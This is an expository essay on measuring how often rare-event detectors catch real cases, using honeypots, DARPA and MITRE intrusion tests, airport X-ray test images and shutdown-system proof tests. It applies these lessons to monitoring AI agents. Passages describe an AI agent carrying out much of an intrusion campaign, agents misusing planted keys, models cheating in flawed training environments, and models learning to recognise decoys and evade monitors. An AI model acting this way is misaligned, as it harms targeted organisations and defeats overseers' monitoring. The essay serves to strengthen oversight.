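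Any contact with a decoy is informative because almost no harmless traffic goes there. An unused address has no legitimate visitors, so traffic to it is hostile, the result of a misconfiguration, or a stray reply to traffic that carried a forged return address. Decoys are therefore a way around Axelsson's base-rate problem. Suppose a company's servers receive 10 million harmless connections a year. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise 10,000 false alarms. If the company also plants a decoy password, and employees try it by accident twice a year while an intruder tries it once, alerting on every use gives a precision of one in three without any method for recognizing attacks.

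The drawback is that an attacker has to come across the decoy. If a worm picks addresses at random and a decoy covers a share f of all addresses, the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches the decoy is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If decoys occupy one in every 256 IPv4 addresses, an attacker trying addresses at random has a better than 95% chance of hitting one within 766 attempts. Reaching the same chance takes about 50 million attempts if the decoys fill only a single block of 256 addresses. An attacker who already has the address of the server they want may never touch a decoy. A fake credential planted inside the network can catch that attacker later if they search for passwords, but it probably won't catch a dishonest employee who knows which accounts are real.

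Attackers who reach a decoy can also abandon the attack or learn to avoid the decoy. Bailey and colleagues acknowledged that some attacks wait for a proper answer from the service, which their responder never gave. A block of addresses that answers every request is also easy to recognize, and attackers could share lists of addresses to avoid, though the researchers had seen no sign of this in worms by 2005. They also found that traffic varied more than a hundredfold between sensors, even after adjusting for block size, and that attackers' preference for nearby addresses didn't explain the variation. The traffic at one decoy is therefore a poor guide to the attacks another network faces.

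These problems limit how well decoys can measure a detector's recall. Suppose a network faces 500 attacks in a year, 450 from indiscriminate scanning and 50 from people who chose the target. The detector would recognize 90% of the scanning attacks and 20% of the targeted ones if the whole attack reached it. Decoys record 150 scanning attacks and no targeted ones. When the company runs its detector on these recordings, it flags 135, which suggests a recall of 90%. But the firewall lets through 10 scanning attacks and 40 targeted ones. The detector catches 9 of the scanning attacks and 8 of the targeted ones, so its recall on the attacks that get in is 34%. Like OpenAI's employee reports, decoys that find mainly the easy cases make the detector look better than it is.

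### An artificial air base

Researchers can avoid waiting for attackers by creating all the traffic themselves, as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did in 1998 and 1999 for the DARPA evaluations that Axelsson cited. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues write in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that they first considered recording a real network while staging attacks on it, but rejected this because it would expose private information and could disrupt important work. Removing the private information first would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web session, and inserting attacks afterward might have left telltale traces.

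The laboratory built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing copies of real websites and editing files. The laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against the base. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with labeled attacks to tune their detectors, then two weeks of unlabeled traffic. The laboratory left out firewalls on purpose because it was testing detection rather than prevention, so every attack reached its target in full.

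| Kind of attack in the 1998 test | Number | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for weaknesses | 17 | about 97% |
| Turning an ordinary account into an administrator's | 38 | about 70% |
| Disrupting a service | 43 | 65% |
| Getting into a machine from outside | 22 | below 35% |

The detectors did worst at catching break-ins from outside, presumably the attacks that most worry the owner of a detector behind a firewall. Many of these attacks were new, and the detectors missed almost all of the new ones.

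The laboratory examined this weakness in the second evaluation. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports results for eight groups and 58 types of attack. When allowed at most ten false alarms a day, the best systems for each category of attack detected an average of 72% of the old attacks that made no attempt at stealth, but only 19% of the new ones. Every system missed the same ten of the 58 types. Some systems had no signature for the attack and others didn't monitor the protocol it used, so adjusting their thresholds would not have helped.

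### McHugh's objections

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that nobody had shown the artificial traffic to resemble real traffic in the ways that matter to a detector. The laboratory said the traffic was similar to what it had measured at Air Force bases, but published little about how it had judged the similarity. Real internet traffic is full of oddities that are not attacks, such as malformed packets and sudden floods caused by badly written software. A detector might raise false alarms about many of these, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included them.

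The artificial base also had very little network traffic. McHugh calculated average rates between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for four days of the 1998 training data. One building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500 kilobits per second, and the whole engineering school averaged about 10,000. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expected for a given mix of traffic, ten a day on the busiest of the four days would become about 100 in that building and almost 2,000 across the school. Lippmann and colleagues considered a system almost unusable once it raised hundreds of false alarms a day. In their account of the 1999 test, they conceded that their traffic was light compared with some large sites, but said it was representative of what they had measured when the project began.

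McHugh also thought the mix of attacks was unrealistic because the laboratory had used roughly similar numbers of each kind, while scans were by far the most common in reports from real networks. At the best rates in the table, a detector would catch about 93% of attacks if nine in ten were scans and the rest were evenly divided among the other kinds, but at most 39% if nine in ten were break-ins from outside. A firewall shifts the mix toward the second case because it blocks many of the scans.

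Participants could also have tuned their detectors to the test. Most of the attacks hit the same three machines, so a detector that ignored the others would have raised fewer false alarms and missed few extra attacks. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this. But more than 90 sites had downloaded the 1998 data by the time of the second report, so the quirks of one simulated base could have influenced detectors for years.

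These criticisms weaken the false-alarm figures more than the gap in detection between old and new attacks. Unrealistic background traffic can easily make a detector seem to raise fewer false alarms than it would in use. It is harder to see how the traffic could lower detection to 19% for new attacks but leave it at 72% for old attacks hidden in the same traffic. McHugh also accepted that the evaluations were the only large, objective comparison available and allowed a rough ranking of systems. Mell, Hu and colleagues, including some of the Lincoln Laboratory team, later acknowledged in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the field still had no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these systems.

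*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examined why few organizations used machine learning to detect unusual traffic, even though researchers had published many studies of such detectors, often with good results. Part of the explanation was that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Normal traffic also varies so much that most unusual events are harmless, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. If an alarm reports only that something is unusual, the analyst has to work out whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson also considered the DARPA data too old for research by then, and good public replacements were scarce because real traffic is private. A researcher could therefore get excellent results on the available data and learn little about whether anybody could use the detector.

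### Testing with blocking switched off

In the ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff test real products by imitating the known methods of particular hacking groups. The evaluations deal with blocking by testing detection and protection separately. ESET, a Slovak security company that took part in the 2025 round, says MITRE let the simulated attackers carry on without interruption in the detection tests. In the protection tests, all of a product's protective mechanisms were on. The setup of the detection tests matches the rule Red Canary described for the 2022 test of managed services.

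In the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking employees and exploiting cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. Eleven companies took part. ESET reports a detection score of 66.67% and a protection score of 100%.

The 66.67% applies to individual steps, not whole attacks. An attack contains many steps, and a single good alert can be enough to reveal it. If a product has a two-in-three chance of flagging each step and the chances are independent, it misses every step of a five-step attack only about 0.4% of the time. However, the chances are unlikely to be independent for steps that use similar methods. ESET says it deliberately doesn't try to label every step, because too many alerts overwhelm analysts. That is reasonable, but a product gets the same score for a step whether it leaves the step unflagged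 by design or fails to recognize it.

The perfect protection score also comes from few tests. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an analysis by a research firm, counts seven protection tests. One contained only harmless activity, and three vendors' products wrongly blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another, in which the attacker altered the trust settings of a login system, because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration. That left five tests with attacks, and five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The dropped test also resembled the cases that were hardest for Anthropic's monitor, in which an action was harmful only because nobody had authorized it.

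MITRE's detection scores measure how a product does on all the staged attacks, including those its protection would have stopped. What a buyer would most like to know is how well it detects the rest. Testers could find out by running the same attacks twice, once with blocking and once without:

recall on what gets through = attacks not blocked in one run but flagged in the other / attacks not blocked

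Suppose blocking stops 90 of 100 attacks, and with blocking off the product flags 80 of the 100. Its overall recall is 80% regardless of which attacks it flags. If it flags 8 of the 10 that blocking would have let through, blocking and detection fail independently. If it flags only 3 of the 10, they tend to fail on the same attacks.

MITRE's design doesn't allow this calculation, because its two parts use different attacks. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes a separate attack plan for protection in the 2024 round, and the 2025 round also had its own short protection tests. MITRE's *Ransomware Protections Micros*, from the 2024 materials, states that the short sequences take place after the attacker has got past traditional preventive measures. That assumption is sensible, but MITRE doesn't select the attacks by whether they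 could have got past those measures.

Some of the test's other omissions follow from its purpose. MITRE bases its scenarios on public information about known groups, so the test can't show how a product would handle unreported methods. With blocking off, the attackers also never have to react to it. After the first detection run, vendors can change their products' settings and try again, so the second result partly measures how well they adapt to a known attack. Vendors also choose whether to take part. Nineteen did in 2024, but Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne were absent in 2025.

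Since 2024, MITRE has mixed harmless activity into its evaluations and counted alerts to try to stop vendors from getting high scores by flagging everything. According to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, some products in that round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. These checks help compare products, but a test environment can't reproduce the base rate of intrusions at a company that goes months without one. Field Effect (2026), a security company's announcement that it would join the 2026 round, includes a notice that the evaluations' results come from a controlled environment and may not reflect performance in production.

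### Decoys and paired tests for AI agents

AI agents need supervision themselves, and they now also carry out intrusions. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organizations, with AI agents doing 80% to 90% of the work. Defenders know almost nothing about what distinguishes such agents from other attackers. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who discuss the campaign in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend building honeypots designed for agents and urge people who already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents' activity.

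Agents could make decoys less useful for writing signatures. Worms send the same payloads repeatedly, and on a typical day the Internet Motion Sensor had already recorded more than 96% of the payloads that reached it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their code and tactics, so a signature taken from one attack may not match the next. That variety would help in measuring recall, because a thousand attacks improvised by agents would be much closer to a thousand separate test cases than a thousand recordings of Blaster, which are nearly identical. The results would still go out of date as the agents changed.

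An AI developer could also use decoys to watch its own agents. It could put a fake signing key in a sandbox that holds no real ones, like that of Claude Code on the web, to see whether an agent would misuse a key. The risk would be small, provided the key opened nothing and any attempt to send it outside failed. If agents tried to misuse the key in 60 of a million runs, the developer would have enough cases in a year to show a recall of 95%, as long as its monitor caught them all. The developer would have to count only attempts to use or send the key, because an agent that reads all the files in a folder will come across the key without trying to misuse it.

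This recall would apply only to agents that seek access or take it when they find it. An agent that overwrites a repository's history because it misread a request already has all the access it needs, so it would never use the key. Models may also learn to recognize decoys, especially if descriptions of them enter the training data, much as attackers could have shared lists of the sensor's addresses. A model like Mythos 5 might also misuse a key because it had concluded the key was fake, which would be as hard to score as the harmful runs in Anthropic's replicas.

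Paired tests could be easier for AI developers than for network defenders. A developer can build a sealed replica of its working environment and run the same constructed attacks with the sandbox on and then off. The monitor reads the complete records from the runs with the sandbox off, and the developer calculates the monitor's recall on only the attacks that the sandbox failed to stop when it was on. If the agent chooses its own actions, the two runs may diverge, so the developer would have to replay fixed actions or repeat each task many times.

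The paired tests would still contain only attacks that somebody had thought of. In the 1999 evaluation, systems detected 72% of known attacks but only 19% of new ones. AI monitors don't depend on fixed signatures the way many of those systems did, so their detection rate may fall less when an attack is new. But the drop can still be very large, as when a human tester found a strategy that Anthropic's full-context monitor almost never caught.

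## Test images in airport X-ray screening

A detector that compares traffic with stored signatures works the same way however long it goes without an attack, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are very rare. For human reviewers, rarity therefore lowers recall and also makes it harder to measure. Airports try to counter both effects by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of ordinary bags. AI developers face the same problem wherever a monitor passes its alerts to a person.

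### Why people miss rare weapons

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed four years of records from 728 X-ray screeners at a European airport. Its figures imply that the average screener looked at roughly 24,000 bags a year. If one bag in ten million held a bomb (a guess, for illustration), that screener would see one about every 400 years. Bombs are rare partly because of the checkpoint itself, since people who expect a search have a good reason not to bring one.

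In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in imitation X-ray images. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

These volunteers were not professionals, but trained screeners show the effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth set contained many weapons. They did better on that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) had 71 professional screeners do the same test twice, once with weapons in one of every eight images and once with weapons in half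 of them. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons when weapons were common, but also raised more false alarms.

How often each kind of item appears seems to matter separately. Players of Airport Scanner, a mobile game about searching bags, spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A screener who often sees knives but rarely bombs may therefore be poor at finding bombs.

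### A higher threshold for saying yes

A screener may miss more weapons because they see less, or because they want more evidence before they call for a search. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose each image gives the screener an impression of danger, which we can treat as a number. For harmless bags the numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for bags with a weapon the mean is higher by d. The screener calls for a search when the number exceeds a threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then:

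miss rate = Φ(t − d)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

Here d measures ability and t measures reluctance to say yes. With d at 2.5 and t at 1, the screener misses 7% of weapons and stops 16% of harmless bags. Raising t to 2 increases misses to 31% and cuts false alarms to about 2%. A higher t could therefore produce miss rates like those of Wolfe's volunteers with no loss of ability.

Such a change need not come from carelessness. If 1% of bags contain a weapon, a screener with this ability would make the fewest mistakes by setting t at about 3.1, because nearly all the mistakes at a lower threshold would be false alarms. The screener would then miss 72% of the weapons. This is a bad policy at an airport only because missing a weapon is much worse than searching a harmless bag.

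Most of the evidence fits a change of threshold. False alarms usually fall along with hits, as they did among Buser's screeners. In experiments by Wolfe and Van Wert, summarized in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, false alarms rose when 98% of bags contained a target. When the researchers raised and lowered the frequency of targets over 1,000 images, people's thresholds changed with it, but their ability to detect targets stayed the same.

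When targets are rare, screeners' ability to spot them may also suffer somewhat. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Someone who never looks at a gun will miss it, whatever their threshold for reporting one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) also cites two studies, one of airport screeners and one of cervical cancer screeners, in which a burst of frequent targets improved ability and lowered the threshold.

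### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection tests screeners during ordinary work by occasionally adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system takes the image from a library of X-rays of real guns, knives and bombs, each shown from several angles, and places it at a random position. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener must examine the bag again without the added image, since the bag could still contain a real weapon. If it hadn't, staff search the bag. A screener who doesn't respond to an added image in time gets a message that they missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

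Airports typically add test images to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. The system records each hit and miss, and European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low. Some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

A fair score takes many tests, because some images are much harder than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone's job. If r is the reliability of one set of tests, a set k times as long has a reliability of:

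kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, 0.8 takes about 170 tests and 0.9 about 390. The average screener at the airport met 345 in half a year.

It is less clear how much the test images improve the detection of real weapons. Buser and colleagues measured how well screeners find the added images, but had no comparison group that worked without them. Even with test images in 3% of bags, weapons are still rare by the standards of laboratory experiments, which typically use a rate of around 2% to study rare targets.

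Showing many test images in short bursts can improve detection. In a 2007 experiment that Chen and Howe describe, Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, and inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained one. People got feedback only during the bursts. They then missed no larger a share of targets in the ordinary bags than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists this as the only one of seven attempted remedies that increased the detection of rare targets. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so the bursts must be repeated regularly.

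### Whether screeners learn the tests

Screeners might recognize the added images by their artificial look. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some had visible faults, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, for example a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon inside a bag.

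The visible faults seem to make only a small difference to how often screeners miss test images. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger gave the same images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task. Weapons that were badly aligned with the objects around them were easier to find, but weapons in implausible positions were not measurably easier. They estimated that removing all the alignment faults would raise the airport's miss rate on test images only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Their model did not include a separate measure of unrealistic hiding places, so the total effect of unrealistic images could be larger.

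An airport could put more of the weapons inside bags, though it should still put some among loose items so that screeners keep checking the trays. It could also use complete images of packed bags that staff have inspected. This works only where screeners can't see the bag on the belt and notice that it doesn't match the image.

Image libraries also become less useful as screeners get to know them. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but hit rates still rose over the four years, and Buser suspects that screeners had become familiar with the items. As scores bunched together near the top, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 92 tests in the first half-year and 205 in the eighth. The screeners may also have become better at detecting threats in general. To find out, an airport could compare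 their hit rates on new and old images of similar difficulty.

A more serious worry is that practice with test images teaches people to find only those weapons. In a laboratory study of 16 young adults, training made them better at finding particular knives, but the improvement did not carry over when the researchers changed the knives' sizes (Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*). The best evidence against this worry comes from Buser and colleagues, who found that screeners who did better on test images were also more likely to catch people carrying real weapons through the checkpoint on the airport's instructions. An earlier study found a modest correlation (0.31) in one dataset and none in another. Test-image scores are therefore somewhat useful for comparing screeners, but they probably overstate how many real weapons the screeners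 would find.

### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, someone tries to get a real prohibited object past screeners who don't know about the test. At the European airport, screeners caught 79.5% of the objects in nearly 1,200 attempts, a lower rate than on test images. Each screener in the analysis faced only two or three covert tests in four years, far too few to score anyone individually. But the combined results gave the airport a check on the test images, which were much more numerous.

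US airport screeners did much worse in the best-known covert tests. In 2015, they failed to stop 95% of dangerous items in an internal test by the Department of Homeland Security, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. News reports counted 67 failures in 70 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 88% to 99%, so 70 attempts were enough to show that the checkpoints were very weak against them. Showing that a checkpoint is good takes more attempts, because even if screeners had caught all 70, their true miss rate could still have been as high as 4%.

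How the testers chose their attempts is a bigger problem than the small sample. Testers look for methods that may defeat a checkpoint, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of how often screeners miss the guns and knives that ordinary passengers carry. The count also does not show whether a screener missed an item in an X-ray image or the failure came at another stage, such as a body search. The difference between the American and European results may come from the tests as much as from the screeners.

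### Seeding the alerts that people review

Reviewers of alerts about AI agents also spend most of their time on harmless cases. Anthropic's five seeded attacks tested only an automated filter, but a company could pass such cases on to its reviewers and record whether the reviewers escalate them. The size of the effects may differ from that in the airport studies, because reading an agent's transcript takes minutes and checking an X-ray image takes seconds.

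The airports' rate of about 3% would be too low for a team that reads about 50 runs a week, as Anthropic's did, because it would give them only three tests every two weeks. It works for screeners because they see thousands of bags. If the team still reads 50 runs a week in total, each test takes the place of a real flagged run.

| Share of runs that are tests | Tests per week | Time to collect 59 tests |
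|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | about 39 weeks |
| 10% | 5 | 12 weeks |
| 20% | 10 | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 25 | under 3 weeks |

Making one in ten items a test seems a reasonable start. The tests would take up a tenth of the reviewers' reading time, and if the reviewers caught all 59, the company could show recall of at least 95% on such tests within a quarter. That result would apply to the team as a whole, since no single reviewer would see enough tests for a reliable individual score.

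The tests should cover each kind of misbehavior that matters. In one experiment that Chen and Howe cite, seeing other tools frequently helped people find a rare tool, but seeing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a rare gun. Similarly, seeding many attempts to steal data may do little to help a reviewer notice that an agent has deleted files without permission.

Tests can still work when reviewers know they exist. Chen and Howe told participants that they would add images with targets and explained why. The added images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants still found more of the ordinary targets than pairs of people who each checked every image without added tests. Announcing tests without running them would probably do little. When Buser told screeners how common weapons would be, the screeners still took about 20 minutes of work to adjust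 their thresholds.

The company should reveal each test after the reviewer has decided and before anyone acts on the alert. Otherwise a fake theft could lead staff to shut down real systems. As at the airport, the reviewer should then reread the run without the inserted attack, in case it contains a real attack. A few tests could stay secret longer, like covert tests at a checkpoint, to show whether an escalated alert reaches someone who responds.

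More frequent tests will probably also produce more false alarms. In Chen and Howe's second experiment, which used imitation tumors, hits and false alarms both rose while ability stayed about the same. Suppose a team reads 2,500 flagged runs a year, 10 of them real cases, and has the ability assumed earlier. At a threshold of 2, it escalates about 7 real cases and 57 harmless runs. If seeding lowers the threshold to 1, it escalates about 9 real cases and 395 harmless runs, or about 140 extra false alarms for each extra real case. That may be worthwhile if a second look takes ten minutes and the missed case could be sabotage, but the company has to staff the second looks. It also has to keep seeding, because the reviewers' threshold is likely to rise again when the tests stop.

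### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic reported a failure of human review in its training process. Automated monitors flag training environments that are broken or let a model cheat, and a person then decides whether each flag is correct. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems arose faster than it could filter or fix them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

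The reviewers' workload is a plausible cause of the wrong dismissals, though Anthropic gives neither a reason for them nor a count. In a four-month field study at an airport, Buser found that screeners' hit rates fell over a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. The rarity of real problems probably doesn't explain the dismissals, because reviewers who ruled on flags must have seen real problems often. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them.

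Wrong dismissals also distort measurements of the monitor's performance. Suppose a monitor flags 100 environments, 60 of them flawed, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 20 of the 60. The monitor's precision appears to be 40% when it is 60%. A company that trusted the reviewers might make the monitor less sensitive to reduce false positives, even though 20 of the apparent false positives were correct flags. Those 20 environments would also be missing from any collection of real cases the company used to test the next monitor.

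Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should reduce wrong dismissals but may also delay more environments that are sound. To measure the effect, Anthropic could have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags. But Chen and Howe warn that when one searcher misses a target, a second tends to miss it too. Seeded tests would avoid this problem because the right answer is known in advance. For these tests, Anthropic could use the 80 flawed environments on which it trained a misbehaving model, provided the reviewers don't recognize them.

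## Proof tests of rarely used shutdown systems in process plants

Airport screeners keep inspecting bags between one weapon and the next, but an automatic shutdown system in a chemical plant may do nothing for years. It typically consists of a sensor, a controller and a valve, and it acts only when normal control has already failed, for example by closing the inlet of a tank that is about to overflow. The better the normal control, the less often the shutdown system is needed, and it can break in the meantime without anybody noticing. Engineers therefore test it on a schedule and use the schedule to calculate how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. Scheduled testing would suit AI monitors well, but much of the calculation would not apply to them.

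### Faults that stay hidden until a test

*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes two ways a shutdown system can fail. A safe failure may stop the plant for no reason, which everybody notices. A dangerous failure may keep the system from acting when it should. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure if the system's own diagnostics don't reveal it. The fault then remains until somebody tests the system or an emergency exposes it.

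Two international standards deal with such failures, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants. Both classify a safety function as low-demand if the plant needs it no more than once a year. Both rate such a function by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. Of the four safety integrity levels, level 1 covers a PFD of 1% to 10%, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

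A proof test is a periodic test that looks for dangerous hidden failures so that staff can repair them. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, explain how the time between tests affects the PFD. If dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the system has failed by time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt). While λt is below about 0.1, this is close to λt. The chance therefore rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, where T is the time between tests, and its average is:

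PFD ≈ λT / 2

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 57 years on average. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the PFD is 0.9%. With a test every five years, the PFD is 4.4%, which lowers the equipment from level 2 to level 1. If the plant needs the shutdown system once every ten years, an accident would occur on average about once in 1,100 years with yearly tests and once in 230 years with five-yearly tests. After 30 years without a test, there would be a 41% chance that the system had failed.

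An operator could not establish the 0.9% from real emergencies. Under the zero-miss bound used for monitors, the shutdown would have to work in about 340 emergencies without a failure, which would take 3,400 years at one emergency per decade. Engineers instead estimate λ from many similar devices. In Green and Bell's example, 750 devices in the same conditions had 14 dangerous failures over ten years, a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Green and Bell add that operators would generally revise the rate used in their calculations only if the observed rate were higher.

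### What an incomplete test leaves unchecked

The formula assumes that each test reveals every dangerous fault and that repairs make the system as good as new. HSE lists reasons why tests often fall short. Testing a canister of explosion suppressant would destroy it. Staff can't test some other parts in the usual way while the plant is running, and testing others that way would expose them to toxic or flammable materials. Green and Bell add that some tests don't check whether a valve closes fully or whether the thin tubes that carry pressure to a sensor are blocked.

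Suppose the regular test, done at intervals of T1, can reveal a share c of the dangerous faults, and the rest come to light only in a complete overhaul at intervals of T2. Then:

PFD ≈ λ × [c × T1 / 2 + (1 − c) × T2 / 2]

With the same λ as before and an overhaul every ten years, the results are as follows.

| Share of faults the test can reveal | PFD with yearly tests | PFD with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
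| 100% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

Testing twelve times as often makes a complete test twelve times as effective, but it hardly helps if the test can reveal only half of the faults. Even after ten years of passed tests, the operator would still know nothing about the other half.

### The Buncefield fire

On the night of December 10, 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, near London, with gasoline. At 3:05 a.m. the tank's level gauge stuck. The control-room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, and the three alarms that depended on the gauge did not sound. A separate high-level switch should then have sounded an alarm and closed the pipeline's valves, but it did not work. Gasoline began to overflow at about 5:37. The vapor formed a cloud about 360 meters across, which exploded soon after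 6:00. The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

The official investigation, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They didn't enter the failures in the defect log, so the operations manager didn't know how often it stuck. The maintenance contractor never found out why it kept sticking.

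The high-level switch had a weight hanging inside the tank. If the gasoline rose too far, the tank's floating lid would lift the weight and trip the switch. To test the switch, staff raised a lever on the outside, which set off the alarm circuit just as the lid would. The lever's middle position left the switch ready to work. Its lower position was for testing switches installed to detect a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle. The manufacturer hadn't explained this to the installer, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever either in the lower position or free to fall into it.

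The test was incomplete because it set off the alarm without the lid lifting the weight, and it could also disable the switch. According to a paper published by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the tank's original switch from the early 1980s could not be checked at all. The new switch could be checked with a lever, but the lever also added a way for the switch to fail. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that the way the companies had designed, installed and maintained the switch "gave a false sense of security". A bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that maintenance tests indicated the switch was working, while operating staff said it wasn't.

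The formula λT/2 leaves out this kind of fault. If each test has a chance q of leaving the switch disabled, the PFD rises by about q however often staff repeat the test. If q is 10%, yearly tests would give a PFD of about 11% instead of 0.9%. The next test might not reveal the problem, since raising the lever presumably set off the alarm whether it started in the middle or at the bottom. Green and Bell recommend recording how the tester finds the equipment, how the tester leaves it, and whether it would have worked in an emergency. But the tester has to know which state is correct, and nobody on the site knew that the lever needed its padlock. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the middle.

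### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

The gauge and the switch failed for different technical reasons, but the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. Poor record-keeping also hid the faults in both. As the gauge became less reliable, the site depended more on the switch, but the switch was often disabled, which left the site more dependent on the gauge. The investigators faulted managers for never examining the two problems together.

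Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describe two ways to allow for common-cause failures between safeguards. If engineers know of a specific shared cause, such as a power cut or a technician who miscalibrates both sensors, they add it to their model as a separate event. For the remaining shared causes, they use a beta factor (β), the share of a device's failures that also affect its partner. If two identical devices can each shut down the plant, and staff test both fully at intervals of T:

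PFD ≈ [(1 − β) × λT]² / 3 + β × λT / 2

The first term is the chance that both devices fail separately, and the second is the chance that they fail together. With the same λ and yearly tests, one device has a PFD of 0.88%, and two fully independent devices would have a PFD of 0.010%, about 86 times lower. With a β of 5%, the improvement is only 17-fold, and with 15% it is sixfold. At a β of 15%, shared causes account for about 95% of the remaining risk, so making the two devices more independent reduces risk more than adding a third of the same kind.

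Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that a β of 15% is more realistic than 5% for the oil and gas industry. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and proposed values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas an industry handbook had suggested 5% to 7%. The results varied a lot, and some installations had no common-cause failures for certain kinds of equipment. The study compared similar devices, so it doesn't give a β for two different layers of protection, such as a gauge and a switch. Engineers try to make those layers independent by separating them physically and using different designs, and they look for anything the layers still share, such as software, procedures or maintenance staff.

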